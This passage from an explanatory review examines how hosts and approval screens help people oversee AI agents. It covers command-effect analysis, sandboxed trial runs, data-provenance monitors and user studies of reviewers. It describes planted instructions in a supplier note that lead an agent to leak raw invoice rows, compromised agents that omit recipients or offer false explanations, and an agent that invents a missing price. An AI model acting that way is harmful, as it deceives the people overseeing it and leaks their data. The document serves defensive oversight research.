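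Finally, the reviewer has to trust the host, which in Agent Step-Up means about 5,600 lines of gateway code, the approval page, the policy and the stored credentials. Because the gateway holds the credentials for every tool, someone who broke into it could act without the agent or the reviewer. Putting the gateway on a separate machine makes it harder for a compromised agent to break in, but adds a system to maintain and defend. A single user running an agent on a laptop may prefer a confirmation window on the same computer, which is simpler but relies on the agent being unable to control that window. Weng considers this protection weakest in a plain text terminal on a shared machine and strongest when approval happens on a separate channel.

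## What if the record is too technical or too long to judge?

The host can, within limits, translate a technical record into plain facts and connect the pending action to the earlier steps that matter. Software that only reads a command often cannot work out its effects, so some hosts first run the command in a reversible trial and report what changed. In a long session, a host can trace an attached file to its sources and state the combined result in a sentence or two.

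Reviewers have reason to want this help. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. Lasting logs of what agents do were wanted by 57.9%. Some 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. These are volunteers' own accounts, and people may overstate how carefully they read. The researchers conclude that tools should make the important parts easier to find, since showing more does not always help.

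### From a command to plain facts

Weng's prototype, which tries to report the effects of a command before it runs, works in four steps:

1. It removes padding and undoes common encodings, so that it analyses what would actually run.
2. It looks for effects that matter for security, such as contacting a server or deleting files irreversibly.
3. If the command starts a local script, it reads the script and looks for the same effects there.
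4. If it cannot establish that the action is harmless, it prompts the reviewer and either names the danger or marks the action uninspectable.

The screen can show a fact about an action even when the software has not worked out every detail. In one of Weng's examples, the agent describes its action as applying recommended editor settings. The prototype's screen shows that the action runs code from the internet, and it gives the server's name, with the original command underneath. A reviewer who cannot read commands can still see that this has little to do with editor settings.

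The prototype also tracks files during a session. It analyses a script when the agent writes it and reuses the result when the agent runs it, which avoids a second prompt. It treats programs built on the same machine as inspectable too, but it does not check every outside component used in the build.

Weng prepared 22 deceptive requests. The prototype explained 17 and marked the other five uninspectable. Weng warns against relying on this result, having written both the software and the requests. An earlier version had also scored perfectly on Weng's own cases but missed common abuses.

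### Why the list of trusted programs causes both errors

In tests, the prototype let 10.0% of misuse commands pass without a prompt and marked 87.0% of normal commands uninspectable. Its list of trusted programs caused both of these main results.

Suppose the list includes a program for copying files. Ordinary copies then go through without a prompt, but so does any harmful use that the software fails to recognise. If Weng removed the program from the list, both the harmful uses and every ordinary copy would trigger a warning.

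Both figures could differ in everyday work because the collection of normal commands has a few examples for each of 6,503 tools, so a rare program counts about as much as one that developers use every hour. Someone who works mostly with listed programs would see fewer warnings. The 10.0% also includes eight commands that Weng considers harmless basic operations.

Better analysis can reduce the errors somewhat. When Weng extended the prototype to recognise more kinds of file changes and more ways of reading passwords, the share of abuses that passed silently fell from 15.0% to 10.0%.

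Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, replace the all-or-nothing list with a score. Their software rewrites a command in a standard form and rates it from 0 to 1 on four aspects: the kind of action, the files it affects, its resemblance to known risky patterns, and its structure. The total is a weighted average:

score = w₁ × action + w₂ × files + w₃ × patterns + w₄ × structure

The weights add up to 1. The software allows commands with low scores, refuses those with high scores, and sends most of those in between to a language model. It treats reading a system file as less risky than changing it, except when the file contains secrets, because reading those can do harm. It keeps the evidence behind each decision, which a host could show to a reviewer.

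In the main test, the software wrongly flagged only 0.91% of harmless commands. Its F1 score was 0.856, where 1 would mean no missed detections or false alarms. But the software judges commands mainly by their text, and what many commands do depends on other files.

### Running the command before asking

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a project. A file in the project determines what the command removes, so it deletes only leftovers in one project but the source code and its history in another. A reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell these cases apart.

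This problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 31 of them, one cause was an approval prompt that showed a command but not its effects. Such reports cannot show how common the problem is, because people rarely report a prompt that worked.

Claude Code users can request an explanation of a command and its risk before they decide whether to approve it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The handbook still advises them to ask which files, account or host the command affects and whether they could undo it. An explanation of the command's text cannot answer these questions if the effects depend on a script that nobody has examined.

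Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that lets an agent's command run but holds back its changes. The user later sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to keep the changes. Holding back changes doesn't stop a command from reading secrets, so YoloFS can also pause a command when it tries to read a file and prompt the user about that file. The agent cannot answer the prompt or make its own changes permanent.

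A test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. After seeing a summary of the changes, the agent undid the damage itself in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, even though in one of them a deployment script had also deleted the source folder. YoloFS still held those changes back for the user to review, but no people took part, so the test does not show whether a user would have noticed the missing folder.

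Wu and colleagues apply this check when each command needs approval. Their system, Caper, saves the state of a sandbox, runs the command there without network access and holds back the output. It then reports lasting file changes, attempted connections and any reading of protected files. A language model separate from the agent reads the report and decides whether to allow the command. If it does, Caper keeps the result of the trial run; otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason for the refusal.

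The approval covers the command's effects as well as the command itself, because Caper keeps the changes that the approver examined. The report is also short, with a median size of 0.9 kilobytes in one benchmark, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw log of the program's activity.

Wu and colleagues tested the approver on 102 tasks in which a tool hid a harmful action. They paired each task with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

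| Information given to the language-model approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation, including the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The approver that read only the conversation prevented much of this harm, but largely by treating everything as suspicious. Showing it predicted effects made it safer but no more selective. Showing it observed effects let it distinguish a dangerous tool from a harmless one, which matters because an approver that blocks most legitimate work is of little use.

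The software by Liu and colleagues did poorly on these tasks, with harm in 69.6% of them. This does not contradict Liu and colleagues' own results, because Wu and colleagues deliberately designed the tasks so that the command's text would not reveal the harm. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the advantage of observing effects was smaller but still clear. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 15.0% with the software by Liu and colleagues and 19.7% without approval.

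A trial run works only for effects that the host can contain and reverse. The host can't reverse a sent email, but the call that sends it already lists the recipients and content. A program might also behave differently in the trial environment or delay its harmful effect until after the trial. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the trial run. They also tested only an automated approver, so it is unclear whether people would benefit as much from the report.

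### Shortening a long record

If a session contains hundreds of commands, a list of each command's effects is still too long for a reviewer to read. One solution is to have a language model condense the record. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tested this for audits of finished work. A model that had not seen the audit's rules turned each record into a short ledger of facts, which an auditor could then use to check many rules.

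Useful ledgers kept each action with its recipients, amounts and files. Ledgers failed on long outputs from agents operating a computer, on rules about the content of messages, and when they did not record who had taken each action. Because a model writes the ledger, the ledger can also omit a crucial fact, as agents' final reports do. A host can copy recipients and amounts directly from the calls, but it then needs a way to decide which of several hundred entries are relevant to the pending action.

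### The auditor and the invoice rows

Hossain and colleagues select the entries by tracing where the data in the pending action came from. In their invoice example, the user allows the auditor to receive only summary totals, but a supplier's note contains planted instructions. These cause the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv and request approval to send the file.

The reviewer can see the violation only by comparing the file with the rows it came from and the restriction the user set at the start, because the pending call alone gives no reason to refuse.

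A full log would contain all three facts, but the reviewer would have to find and connect them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record agents' work, recommends a single chain that links the sources of data, the values in each call, the outputs and their later uses. Hossain and colleagues' monitor does this by recording the files involved in each call and the observed effects.

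Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor gives it the combined ancestry of everything that went into it:

L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ … ∪ L(input k)

L is a file's recorded ancestry, ∪ combines ancestries, and ⊇ means the new file's ancestry includes at least everything in the combined ancestries. If the agent reads the raw invoices and a blank template and then writes report.csv, report.csv inherits the ancestry of both. Renaming or copying report.csv does not remove its link to the invoices.

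Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the effect and compares it with the user's restrictions. It returns one of three verdicts:

- **Unknown**, if the record is too incomplete to trace the data involved.
- **Violation**, if the record is complete and the effect would break a restriction.
- **Allowed**, if the record is complete and the monitor finds no violation.

The monitor first checks whether the record is complete so that it doesn't treat a gap as proof of safety. If the agent had used a tool the monitor could not observe, report.csv might contain anything, and "unknown" would be the accurate answer.

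### When everything looks sensitive

The monitor cannot judge the invoice case from the file's sources alone, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows. A rule against sending anything derived from those rows would block the job the user requested. The monitor therefore also has to consider how the agent produced the file, and treat adding up amounts differently from copying rows.

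When an agent writes a summary after reading 20 documents, the host cannot easily tell which of them influenced the text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes the cautious solution, which is to give the output the sensitivity labels of everything the model has read. This keeps track of every sensitive source, but the labels accumulate until every piece of data carries all of them and they no longer help, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls "label explosion".

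On an approval screen, this would mean a warning about confidential data on nearly every email. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to test whether a better arrangement of agents would prevent the build-up, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. The better arrangement helped but could not prevent the build-up entirely, so they argue that systems also need a way to remove labels. In the invoice case, someone could define a rule that a column total no longer counts as raw data.

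Another approach is to estimate which inputs actually influenced an output. In a test with a small language model, *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, which reduced false warnings, but it also missed some real connections between inputs and outputs (a miss rate of 3.9%).

Simple tracking can also miss connections when a model paraphrases a text. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares meaning as well as wording. On its own benchmark, it identified data flows with an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a label-based system. However, it analyses sessions afterwards, so it does not warn the user before an email goes out. Both methods produce estimates, which a screen would have to present as less certain than a recipient's address copied from the call.

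### Stating the combined consequence

Once the monitor has traced the file, the host has to explain the result to the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues propose four design principles:

1. **Restate the user's intent.** The card quotes the original restriction, so the reviewer does not have to remember it.
2. **Bind the review to the exact action.** The card shows the tool, file and recipient from the host's record, and the host checks again if any of them changes.
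3. **Compose the consequence.** One statement combines the pending action with the earlier steps that affect its meaning.
4. **Keep every claim checkable.** Each statement links to the entries that support it, and the card shows gaps in the evidence as gaps.

In the invoice case, the card shows the user's instruction to send only totals at the top, followed by the file's history and the details of the pending email. Just above the buttons, it shows a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The card highlights the two log entries behind this statement, and the reviewer can open them.

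The statement describes the effect without labeling it a violation, so the reviewer must interpret the restriction. This is sensible when the restriction's wording is open to argument. If the user had written "only the important figures", for example, software would have little basis for deciding whether one large invoice could be included.

### Testing the monitor

A consequence statement can help only if the monitor finds the consequence. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on this without reviewers, separately from their study of how people respond to the card.

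The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. Among 120 harmless counterparts, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" for two. It detected 95.0% of violations visible in the pending call, compared with 86.2% of those that depended on earlier steps.

In a second test, two agents worked through tasks containing attacks. The researchers compared a host that approved everything with one that blocked both violations and unknown cases:

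| Agent and host | Attack runs with an unauthorised effect | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, everything approved | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, monitor blocks | 5.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, everything approved | 48.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, monitor blocks | 5.8% | 88.3% |

Blocking prevented most of the harm and reduced legitimate work by about three percentage points. But both agents were small models, and the runs were repeated versions of only 24 attack scenarios and their harmless counterparts. The results show the method can work on scenarios like these, but a company's real files and tools could be much harder to trace.

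The researchers also removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered. Without the links between files, it found only 60.0% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. Without the comparison with the user's restrictions, it found 37.5%, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120. A general warning about sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for checking what this user prohibited.

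Incomplete records caused a different problem. When the monitor received only part of the record of the agent's actions, it detected 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. Because the host blocked unknown cases, unauthorised effects rose only slightly, from 5.0% to 6.7% of attack runs with the Llama agent, but the share of harmless runs completed fell to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a reviewer and stating what evidence is missing. This could save some of the legitimate work, but it would add approval requests, and the reviewer may be no better able than the monitor to find the missing evidence.

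### Trusting the host's summary

A reviewer who relies on a consequence statement has to trust the host's interpretation of the record as well as the record itself. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could accept a confident but wrong statement without checking it, which is the same problem that agents' own explanations create. A clear sentence from trusted software might even be more persuasive than one labelled as untrusted.

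The fourth principle addresses this problem. If the card states that report.csv came from raw invoice rows, the reviewer can open the two entries and confirm it within seconds. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to check when checking takes little effort. The host software writes the statements, so developers can test it and correct its errors more easily than the agent's. The agent also cannot reword the statements to suit a particular reviewer.

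Links to evidence protect against false statements better than against missing ones. In the seven cases that the monitor missed, it would have had no violation to describe, so the reviewer would have had no link to follow and the card might have suggested that nothing was wrong. Access to the full file history gives a careful reviewer another chance to find the problem, but the reviewer then has to do the work that the statement was meant to save. Hossain and colleagues propose a further study that would show people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and measure how often they notice.

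## Do people reject more harmful actions when they are shown the record?

In the experiment that tests this most directly, people rejected more harmful actions when the screen showed them more of the record. Reviewers who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of harmful requests, and those who saw the full record approved 32.5%. When the screen arranged the same record around the consequence of the action, the rate was 24.2%, but the study was too small to establish that the arrangement caused the further drop.

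In other experiments, people checked an agent's finished work or watched the agent work. Better displays did not reliably help them catch errors, and one display made people more confident about the errors they missed.

### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and asked them to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of workflows of up to 12 steps. After two practice decisions, each participant judged six harmless requests and six harmful ones, which gave 960 decisions in total, excluding practice.

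The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four screens. The simplest showed a short description of the action, and the next added the exact values in the tool call. The third also quoted the user's original instructions and listed every earlier step in order. The fourth was the card from the invoice example, where the host connects the earlier steps to the pending action in one statement.

The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful requests that people approved. A screen could lower this rate by making people refuse everything, so the researchers also reported the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless requests that people approved.

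| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact values added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and chronological log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence card | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Each percentage comes from 120 decisions. Between the first screen and the last, unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points and legitimate approvals by 5.8. People therefore became better at telling the two kinds of request apart, rather than just more suspicious. They also answered more comprehension questions correctly, 81.7% with the consequence card compared with 57.1% with the short description.

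Adding information accounted for most of the drop in unsafe approvals, 22.5 points. Hossain and colleagues do not give an interval for this difference. Their interval for the last two screens extends about 12 points either side of the estimate, and one of similar width around 22.5 points would be well above zero. The exact values alone account for 11.7 points, but this is less certain because a similar interval would reach roughly zero.

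It is harder to tell which information helped, because the third screen added the user's instructions and the log together. A reviewer needs both in the invoice case, but could spot the weekly report's second recipient from the user's request and the values in the call. An experiment that added the instructions and the log separately could show whether a short screen is enough for simple cases like the weekly report.

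Even when the consequence card showed them all the facts, reviewers approved 29 of the 120 harmful requests.

### The same facts in a different order

The chronological log and the consequence card contain identical facts. In the invoice case, the log already has an entry showing that the agent selected raw rows, and the card only connects that entry to the pending email. If people decide better with the card, it should be because of how the card organises the facts.

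Participants approved 39 harmful requests with the log and 29 with the card, a raw difference of 8.3 points. This could easily mislead, because the 12 decisions of one person are not independent. A few unusually cautious people in one group could produce a gap of this size whatever the screen showed. The same scenarios also recurred across participants, and some were harder than others. Hossain and colleagues therefore fitted a model of this form:

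log-odds of approval = screen + task area + workflow length + position in the session + reviewer + scenario

The reviewer term accounts for some people approving more requests than others, and the scenario term accounts for some requests being harder to judge. The effect of the screen is estimated after adjusting for both.

After this adjustment, the card lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The card probably helps, and may help a lot, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a slight harm.

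The result is uncertain mainly because the study was small. If the true difference were 8.3 points, an experiment would need about 455 harmful requests per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. With six harmful requests per reviewer, that is about 76 reviewers per screen, compared with the 20 that Hossain and colleagues had. Accounting for the correlation between decisions by the same person would raise the number needed.

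The effect on harmless requests is similarly uncertain. The card lowered legitimate approvals by an estimated 1.7 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 10.9 points to a gain of 7.5. Hossain and colleagues say they cannot claim that the card keeps legitimate approvals within five points of the rate with the log.

The card's clearest advantage over the log was speed. Decisions took about 5.4 seconds less, with an interval (0.1 to 11.0 seconds) that just excludes zero. Participants found the two screens about equally demanding (workload scores of 43.0 and 44.3), and both more demanding than the short description (27.3). The card seems to save people some of the work of connecting the facts, but they still have to read them.

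Participants also rated their confidence in each decision. Hossain and colleagues compared these ratings with the results using the Brier score, which is the average of

(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, because they mean that people were confident when they were right and doubtful when they were wrong. The score was 0.210 with the short description, 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the card.

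The results by type of violation suggest where the card may fail:

| Type of harmful request | Approved with the log | Approved with the card |
|---|---|---|
| Harm visible in the pending call | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Harm visible only with earlier steps | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Workflows of 12 steps | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Harm that depends on a chain of several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

These groups are small and overlap, so the differences between them are only suggestive. But the last row is a concern, because reviewers most need help with long chains. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement compresses too much when data passes through several files, and propose a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead.

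### If most requests are harmless

Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful, a much higher share than in normal use. Suppose instead that an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and that reviewers approve harmful and harmless requests at the same rates as in the study. With the short description, they would approve five or six harmful requests and refuse about 82 harmless ones. With the consequence card, they would approve two or three harmful requests and refuse about 140 harmless ones.

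The card would prevent about three more harmful actions, but it would also add 58 mistaken refusals and, based on the median times, nearly five hours of reading. That is worthwhile if a harmful action means leaking a customer database, but not if it means giving a file a bad name.

The rates would probably change as well. These volunteers met a harmful request every minute or two, which gave them good reason to read carefully, and they had little else to do during a 20-minute session. In a small user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of the 16 participants said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

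### Errors that step lists hide

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers who check finished work. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype that asks users before taking risky steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

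In the first study, participants used the prototype's existing display. It lists the agent's steps in text with summaries in between, and shows screenshots and a live view of the browser alongside. To imitate normal multitasking, the researchers had each participant run three tasks at once:

| Task | Completed attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the online cart | 1 of 9 |
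| Collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

Both the agent and the person contributed to these failures, because the agent made the errors and the person did not correct them. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

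The single failure in the pizza task shows how a log can mislead. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and believed the log's report that the cart now held three items, although the browser showed that only two were in the cart.

This log was a text account of the agent's steps, and it could be wrong. An action record kept by the host would be more reliable, but only if it included results. If the agent clicks the right button but a shop's website fails to add the item, a record of clicks alone would not show the failure.

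Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or checked the steps only when the answer seemed odd. This saves time when errors are obvious, but people have no reason to look further when they see a plausible estimate of a child's ticket price. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Others complained that the text was long, repetitive, and hard to resume following after doing something else.

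### Three shorter summaries

The second study compared three ways of shortening the steps. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A "citation" summary briefly explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet, each with a checkbox ticked if the agent had met it, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For a museum membership, one assumption was that the family would not bring guests.

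Participants judged whether finished answers were correct. They could also say they didn't have enough information, which counted as the correct response for some tasks.

| Summary | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39.1% | 91.7% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52.2% | 83.3% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65.2% | 100% | 525 s |

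The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. Each type of summary was also tested on a different set of three tasks, so the specification may have done best partly because its tasks were easier. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This may explain why the flowchart did badly, since it shows the overall approach clearly but makes it hard to tell whether each step worked.

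The same weakness affects a stated plan, which can be sensible even if the agent carries it out badly. But participants also struggled without information about the process. With the specification, which shows the least about the order of events, they went back to the full list of steps eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary.

Evidence could reassure people even when they did not check it properly. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the screen showed supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. Some participants missed relevant screenshots when a claim had several, and others believed they had checked thoroughly when they had not.

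Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions, which showed them choices the agent had made without asking. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. In the aquarium task, a note that the youth price was missing would have been more useful than another description of the pages the agent visited.

### Faster checking and more confidence in missed errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the most useful parts into one screen. It kept the full list of steps and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted.

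Twelve new participants judged four answers with this screen and four with a version of the original screen. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the browser freely and had about five minutes per task.

To compare the screens, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in units of the normal spread between results:

*g* = J × (average with the new screen − average with the original) ÷ *s*

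Here *s* is the standard deviation and J is a small correction for the number of participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Original screen | New screen | *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

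Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new screen, although the interval for that difference includes zero. Accuracy rose slightly, but the published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen. The whole gain came from two correct answers that people wrongly rejected with the original screen and accepted with the new one.

The rise in confidence is the most worrying result, and the only one of the three whose interval excludes zero, though only barely. People who missed an error with the original screen tended to be unsure of their verdict, so they might have asked a colleague or looked again. With the new screen, people missed just as many errors but were less unsure, so they had less reason to check.

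The way the researchers prepared the screen is a likely explanation for the extra confidence. They wrote the requirements and highlights by hand, but followed the agent's own account even where it was wrong. If the agent falsely claimed to have met a requirement, the screen showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these wrong ticks may have contributed to the extra confidence.

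This may also be why their result differs from that of Hossain and colleagues, whose participants judged their own decisions better with the consequence card. That card drew on a trusted record, and its statements in the study were correct. The tasks also differed, since participants in one study decided whether to allow an action and those in the other decided whether an answer was right. Both studies had few participants, so chance could also explain some of the difference.

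Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the new screen's benefit. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a separate study of 36 people overseeing coding agents, found a similar problem with confidence. Participants' confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A host can log that a reviewer opened a file or ran a test, but that is weak evidence that the reviewer checked the right thing.

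### Watching an agent meet manipulative websites

Some agents operate a browser much as a person does, which exposes them to "dark patterns", designs that push visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a consent box ticked in advance. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people protect themselves better when they oversee an agent than when they browse alone, in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*.

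The researchers built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design. Each of the 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. They watched a recording that showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and they could pause or skip it. Letting the recording continue counted as approval. Participants did not know the study was about manipulation.

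Overseeing the agent raised the share of people who avoided the manipulation on ten of the 16 websites and lowered it on two. On the other four, everyone avoided it in both conditions. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, but their figures add up to 14 only if the four ties are counted as improvements.

The agent deserves some of the credit. In an earlier test without people, Operator had avoided 11 of the manipulations by itself and had stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those 11 websites, at least 90% of the people overseeing it avoided the manipulation. The five on which Operator had left the decision to the user went less well:

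| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded consent | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Relevant information hidden in the page | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each percentage is based on only about 11 people. Oversight helped with the first four manipulations, but at least half of the participants still fell for the last three. These three are the most similar to an approval request because they require a person's judgment, and the websites withheld or disguised the information needed to make it.

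Participants often avoided harm without recognising it, by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This is a sensible precaution, but in a real product it would also stop some harmless work, and the study did not measure how much.

Participants said they had not noticed a manipulative design in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. Several explained that they had looked only at the product the agent chose and had not seen the alternatives. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. An approval card carries the same risk because it directs attention to one proposed action. For example, it can show the correct price of a flight without showing that a cheaper one was available.

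Eight participants said the split display had them switching back and forth between the plan and the actions, and that they often missed something as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed that the agent had bought the cheapest item and asked the researchers whether that was correct. If the agent had given its reasons, participants would have had to check those too.

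### Plans, rules and individual approvals

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of sharing work between a person and an agent, with 48 participants using live websites. The four differed in how the user delegated the work and how closely the user stayed involved while the agent carried it out.

Agents took fewer problematic actions when they and their users worked from a plan. But when such an action was visible, users with a plan were not correspondingly better at stepping in to correct it. Interviews suggested that people intervened when they could tell that their judgment was needed, and that having a stop button was not enough.

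Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested another way to involve people before the agent acts. The 113 participants had no professional software background and supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a language model reviewed each action. The third group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

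The rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer excessive actions than individual approval did (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points fewer than review by the model. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. They themselves approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

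Based on Yan's figures, about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead in the group with rules, and about 40% in the group that approved each action. The second number is close to the 43.3% that Hossain and colleagues found for reviewers who saw the exact values, although the tasks were too different for a proper comparison. In both studies, people often did not refuse when they had a clear opportunity to.

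All three groups faced the same actions, but people with rules approved more of the excessive ones when the system asked them. Their decisions therefore depended on more than what the prompt displayed. Yan compared three complete designs that differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the experiment which feature made people more permissive.

### No test of who wrote the text

The case for trusted rendering depends on who produces the text on the screen. None of these comparisons was designed to test that:

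| Study | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, first three screens | Amount of information |
| Hossain and colleagues, last two screens | Order and organisation of the same facts |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Length and organisation of summaries based on the agent's account |
| Tang and colleagues | Working alone or overseeing an agent |
| Chen and colleagues | How users delegate work and how closely they stay involved |
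| Yan | Who decides, and whether users set rules in advance |

The first step in the study by Hossain and colleagues comes closest to testing this, because it added values from the call to a short description. But the description stayed on the screen, and the researchers did not show a true description to some participants and a false one to others. The drop from 55.0% to 43.3% indicates how much it helps to make a brief prompt more specific. The benefit could be larger or smaller when the prompt contains a convincing lie.

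The experiments on explanations have the opposite gap. Danry and colleagues, for example, showed people true and false explanations of headlines, but gave them no trusted record to check the explanations against. Reviewers at a well-designed approval screen would have both the record and the agent's explanation, and might believe the record, believe the agent, or read only whichever came first.

A direct test would keep the pending action the same and vary what reviewers see. For the weekly report, one group would see only the agent's sentence about emailing the boss, another would see only the host's card with both addresses, and a third would see both the sentence and the card. The test would also need harmless emails with accurate descriptions, to show whether the card makes people refuse legitimate requests.

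No experiment of this kind with human reviewers appears to have been published. Kodathala and colleagues compared an agent's false descriptions with a card produced by the host, but they used only simulated approvers.

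## Should the reviewer see the model's explanation at all?

An approval screen should never show the reviewer only the agent's explanation, but it is less clear whether the explanation should appear beside the host's record. In simulations, adding the explanation did no harm when the reviewer compared the record with the user's task, but it cancelled the record's entire benefit when the reviewer believed the explanation. It is unknown how often people would believe it.

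Designers can choose among four policies. For the weekly report, they work out as follows:

| Policy | What the reviewer sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | The agent's sentence about emailing the boss | The agent can leave out the second address |
| Explanation beside the record | Both addresses, and the agent's sentence in a box marked untrusted | The reviewer may read only the sentence |
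| No explanation | Both addresses | The reviewer does not learn why the agent added one |
| Checked claims | Both addresses, and the host's verdict on specific claims the agent made | The host can check only facts that it holds |

### What an explanation adds

A tool call shows what the agent will do but not why. Suppose the second address belongs to the boss's assistant, who asked for a copy in an earlier email. The card shows an unexpected recipient, and a reviewer who sees nothing else will probably refuse. If the agent adds that the assistant asked for a copy on Monday, the reviewer knows which email to look for, so the explanation makes checking easier, as the link to the purchase order did in the invoice example. Some participants who checked agents' finished work also struggled when they could not follow how the agent had done it.

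A compromised agent could write the same sentence about an attacker's address. The label "untrusted" shows who wrote the sentence but does not help the reviewer judge whether it is true.

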